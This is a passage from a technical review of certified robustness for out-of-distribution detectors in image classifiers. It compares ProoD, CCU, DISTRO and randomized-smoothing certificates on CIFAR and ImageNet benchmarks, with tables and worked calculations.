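ProoD's guarantees weaken only gradually as the radius grows. At 8/255, about three times the training radius of 0.01, the GAUC on the four CIFAR-10 tests was 6 to 8 points lower than at the training radius. ProoD also trains more consistently than ATOM and ACET. In five runs on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as outliers, its GAUC against CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

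### The discriminator is the weak part

Tighter proofs would barely improve these guarantees, because the gap between them and the results under attack is already so small. Improving them much further would require a better discriminator. The confidence on an in-distribution image can exceed the upper bound on an OOD input's confidence only if the image's w exceeds the discriminator's upper bound on w for that input. ProoD's GAUC therefore can't be higher than that of the discriminator alone.

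For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the discriminator has a GAUC of 57.1% and a clean AUC of only 62.9%, so it hardly distinguishes the two sets even with no attacker. Larger networks don't seem to help. Meinke and colleagues tried ten discriminators of different widths and depths and found no link between a network's size and its guarantee.

On CIFAR-100, the discriminator's GAUC is between 26% and 67%, but ProoD's is at most 22.5%. Much of the loss comes from the shift of 5 set by the selection rule. With this shift, an upper bound of 0.2 on the discriminator's output guarantees only that the confidence is at most 97%, and the classifier's confidence on many genuine images is lower than that. With Tiny Images as outliers, the rule gave a shift of 1. ProoD's GAUC was then higher, at 23% to 34%, but its clean AUC against CIFAR-10 was 80.5%, compared with 83.9% for OE.

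The proven bounds and the attack results differ widely only on uniform noise, where the GAUC for CIFAR-10 is 35.0% and the AAUC is 94.7%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a better attack would lower the AAUC, which is a further reason to distrust the near-perfect scores of ATOM and ACET on noise.

### What happens at a real threshold

At the usual threshold, ProoD guarantees almost nothing, even though its guaranteed AUC on aircraft is 67%. The guaranteed FPR95 is 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 100% in the other eleven tests. Attacks got at least 98.7% of OOD inputs accepted in every test, so the guarantees are weak because the detectors are vulnerable, not because the proofs are loose. Without an attack, ProoD's CIFAR-10 detector accepts 9.1% of house-number images and no classroom images.

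The shift is part of the reason. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector has to accept every image with confidence above 50% to keep 95% of the familiar images. A rejection is then guaranteed only if the discriminator's shifted output stays below 0.44 throughout the ball. With a shift of 3, the original output has to stay below 0.04, and a discriminator this weak rarely gives outputs that low.

A system that depends on ProoD to catch manipulated OOD inputs would therefore need a much higher threshold, and it would flag many more familiar images. Another option is to give the discriminator its own threshold and flag any input that fails either test. On Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator alone has a guaranteed FPR95 of 64% to 68% on flowers, aircraft and cars. Using both tests would raise the false alarm rate to at most 10% and guarantee that about a third of those inputs are rejected even under attack.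 It would guarantee nothing on smooth noise, where the discriminator accepts every image even without an attack.

### Combining ProoD with a robust classifier

ProoD does not protect familiar inputs against attack, but it can use a classifier that does. Meinke and colleagues attached their CIFAR-10 discriminator to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that correctly classifies 87.35% of clean images, and 58.5% when an attacker changes them by up to 8/255. They did no further training, so both figures stayed the same. The table shows detection at a radius of 0.01 for two of their four OOD sets.

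| OOD inputs | Detector | Clean AUC | GAUC | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Robust classifier alone | 82.7% | 0.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | With ProoD's discriminator | 82.9% | 14.3% | 75.6% |
| SVHN | Robust classifier alone | 90.0% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| SVHN | With ProoD's discriminator | 90.4% | 17.9% | 84.5% |

The discriminator improves the measured results by at most half a point. The robust classifier on its own already withstands these attacks much better than standard ProoD, whose AAUC is 46.8% on CIFAR-100. However, its accuracy is more than seven points lower.

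The guarantee, however, is much weaker than in standard ProoD. The proof assumes that an attacker can make the classifier fully certain, so the classifier's robustness does not improve the guarantee. Adversarially trained classifiers also tend to be less confident about familiar images, so those images are less likely to exceed the ceilings. The true worst-case AUC on CIFAR-100 could be anywhere between 14% and 76%.

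### Forcing confidence down far from the data

Meinke and Hein were the first to provably stop a ReLU network from becoming overconfident far from the data, with a method called certified certain uncertainty (CCU). It uses the same mixture as ProoD but calculates w from two density models, one for familiar images and one for outliers. With r(x) as the familiar density divided by the outlier density, and equal weight on both,

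confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K · r(x)) / (1 + r(x))

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. During training, Meinke and Hein keep every outlier bump at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Narrower bumps fall off faster, so r(x) shrinks to zero far from the data and the confidence approaches 1/K. In one dimension, suppose a familiar bump and an outlier bump are both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. For a ten-class problem, the upper limit on confidence is then 38% at x = 2 and 10.4% at x = 4.

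The same formula covers a whole ball of radius R. The proof assumes the input is R closer to every familiar bump and R further from every outlier bump, which is at least as extreme as any point in the ball. Meinke and Hein used this to find balls around uniform noise images in which CCU's confidence stays within 10% of its minimum, so at most 11% for ten classes. Under attacks inside these balls, CCU had an AUC of 100% for all five in-distribution sets they tried, while OE's was at most 36%.

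CCU helps little with real photographs, because a hundred Gaussians describe images only crudely. Bitterwolf and colleagues raised CCU's confidence on the chimpanzee photograph with the same change of at most 0.01 that fooled OE.

ProoD gets its guarantee far from the data from a simple constraint: every weight in the discriminator's last layer must be negative. The proof follows an input x outwards as a factor β grows:

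1. As in the theorem about ReLU networks, the ray βx eventually stays in one affine region. The outputs of the discriminator's second-to-last layer are then β · a + b, for some fixed vectors a and b.
2. These outputs come from ReLU units, so they can't be negative. This has to hold for every large β, so no entry of a can be negative.
3. If at least one entry of a is positive, that unit's output grows without limit. Its weight in the last layer is negative, so g falls towards minus infinity.
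4. The discriminator's output w therefore approaches 0, and the ceiling on the confidence approaches 1/K.

For example, if g(βx) = 3 − 0.05β, then w is about 0.12 at β = 100 and 0.001 at β = 200.

The argument fails if every entry of a is zero, because the discriminator's output then stays constant along the ray. Meinke and colleagues ran 100 gradient-based attacks to search for such directions, but w fell to zero in all of them. Even in such a direction, the confidence could not reach 100%, because negative weights keep g from exceeding its constant term.

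Low confidence far from the training data has limited practical value for images. Franco and colleagues note that it does not necessarily improve detection, because software usually scales pixel values to a fixed range before they reach the network.

### DISTRO: removing noise before classifying

Franco and colleagues extended ProoD to protect familiar inputs as well. Their method, DISTRO, adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it in a single step, which should also remove much of an attacker's perturbation. The classifier sees the cleaned image, while ProoD's discriminator sees the original. DISTRO needs no further training because all the networks are pretrained.

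On CIFAR-10, DISTRO keeps ProoD's accuracy of about 95.5%. When AutoAttack altered the familiar images by up to 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. At 8/255, DISTRO classified 27.1% correctly and ProoD none. Most of this improvement comes from the denoiser, since placing it in front of an OE classifier without a discriminator gave almost the same results.

The table shows how well DISTRO detects OOD inputs at a radius of 0.01, averaged over the eight sets that Franco and colleagues also used to re-test ATOM and ACET. As in those tests, the retrained models were trained with outliers from OpenImages instead of Tiny Images.

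| In-distribution set | Models | Detector | Clean AUC | GAUC | AAUC | FPR95 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Released | ProoD | 98.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Released | DISTRO | 98.7% | 59.5% | 83.2% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | ProoD | 96.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | DISTRO | 96.8% | 59.9% | 71.7% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Released | ProoD | 90.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 97.1% |
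| CIFAR-100 | Released | DISTRO | 90.9% | 37.5% | 62.8% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | ProoD | 89.5% | 37.7% | 49.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | DISTRO | 88.9% | 29.7% | 51.9% | 79.3% |

DISTRO's AAUC is higher than ProoD's in every case, but its guarantee is never better. The denoiser may have made the detector more robust, or only made the attack less effective. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the random noise makes gradients erratic and weakens standard attacks. They ran AutoAttack in a mode meant for random defences when they measured accuracy, but they describe no such adjustment for the attacks on OOD inputs. The much smaller gains with the retrained models are another reason for caution.

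### Testing the smoothing certificate

Franco and colleagues also propose a certificate that works for any classifier. It limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (its l2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value. It uses randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier by its average prediction over many noisy copies of the input. If the input moves slightly, the old and new clouds of noisy copies mostly overlap, so the average can't change quickly. For noise with standard deviation σ, a smoothed confidence of p can rise over a distance r to at most

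p + 0.80 · r / σ

where 0.80 is √(2/π), rounded. Their theorem sets the distance to σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The ceiling is then p + 0.80 · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.12, the value they used, a smoothed confidence of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.03 and a ceiling of 80%. A smoothed confidence of 0.9 gives a ceiling of 192%, which rules nothing out. The ceiling passes 100% at a smoothed confidence of about 0.66, where the radius is only 0.05. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 makes a perturbation of length 0.55, eleven times that radius. The certificate therefore gives no useful guarantee against the attacks that ProoD and GOOD were built to withstand.

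The guarantee has other limits, some of which Franco and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. The average can't be computed exactly, so they estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and the result holds only with high probability. The radius also differs from image to image and shrinks to zero as p falls to one half. The theorem gives no ceiling when p is below one half, and a good detector gives most OOD inputs a p in that range.

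Franco and colleagues give every input without a certificate a score of 0. An OOD image with a smoothed confidence of 0.45 therefore counts as perfectly rejected, although it hasn't been proved that an attacker couldn't raise its confidence. They also use ceilings in place of the scores of familiar images, whereas a GAUC should compare the ceilings of OOD inputs with the actual scores of familiar ones. Since the ceiling rises with the smoothed confidence p, using ceilings for both puts certified images in the same order as p does. Their l2 "guaranteed AUC" therefore measures how well smoothed confidence ranks unattacked images, with all those at or below one half tied.

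ATOM's results show that a high l2 GAUC can be misleading. The released CIFAR-10 model has an l2 GAUC of 97.2%, the highest of the released models and well above DISTRO's 89.0%. Yet its AAUC is 44.7% at a radius of 0.01, and the certified accuracy test could not confirm the label of any familiar image.

A sounder certificate is possible with the same mathematics. Franco and colleagues say that the limit on the rate of change fails when p is at most one half, but their proof never requires p to be above one half. One could therefore fix a radius r for all images, add 0.80 · r / σ to the smoothed confidence of every OOD input, and leave the scores of familiar inputs unchanged. This would be a real guarantee, though only against very small changes. With a radius of 0.03, an OOD input with a smoothed confidence of 20% would have a ceiling of 40%.

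### Certificates from 2026

Smoothing is still used, though not always with a certificate. Stoica and colleagues report only attack results for ROSS, which uses 25 noisy copies per image and so needs far less computation than certification with 10,000. Processing time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds because a graphics processor can handle all 25 copies at once.

Other recent certificates address different threats. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives, so an attacker can try to corrupt what it learns. The certificate limits how often the detector flags familiar inputs. In a test, the attacker moved the features of OOD inputs towards those of their nearest familiar neighbours. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 6% throughout, as guaranteed, but the share of OOD inputs that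 the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the features had moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, certify the detection of altered familiar inputs. If a classifier's output changes at a limited rate, a small perturbation that flips the label leaves the image near the boundary between classes, where the top two outputs are close together. The detector rejects any input whose top two outputs are close. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it rejected every successful attack in the tests, and the certificate covered 62% to 82% of them. However, at a perturbation length of 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%. The certificate does not apply to OOD inputs,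 which have no correct label to flip and can lie far from any boundary between classes.
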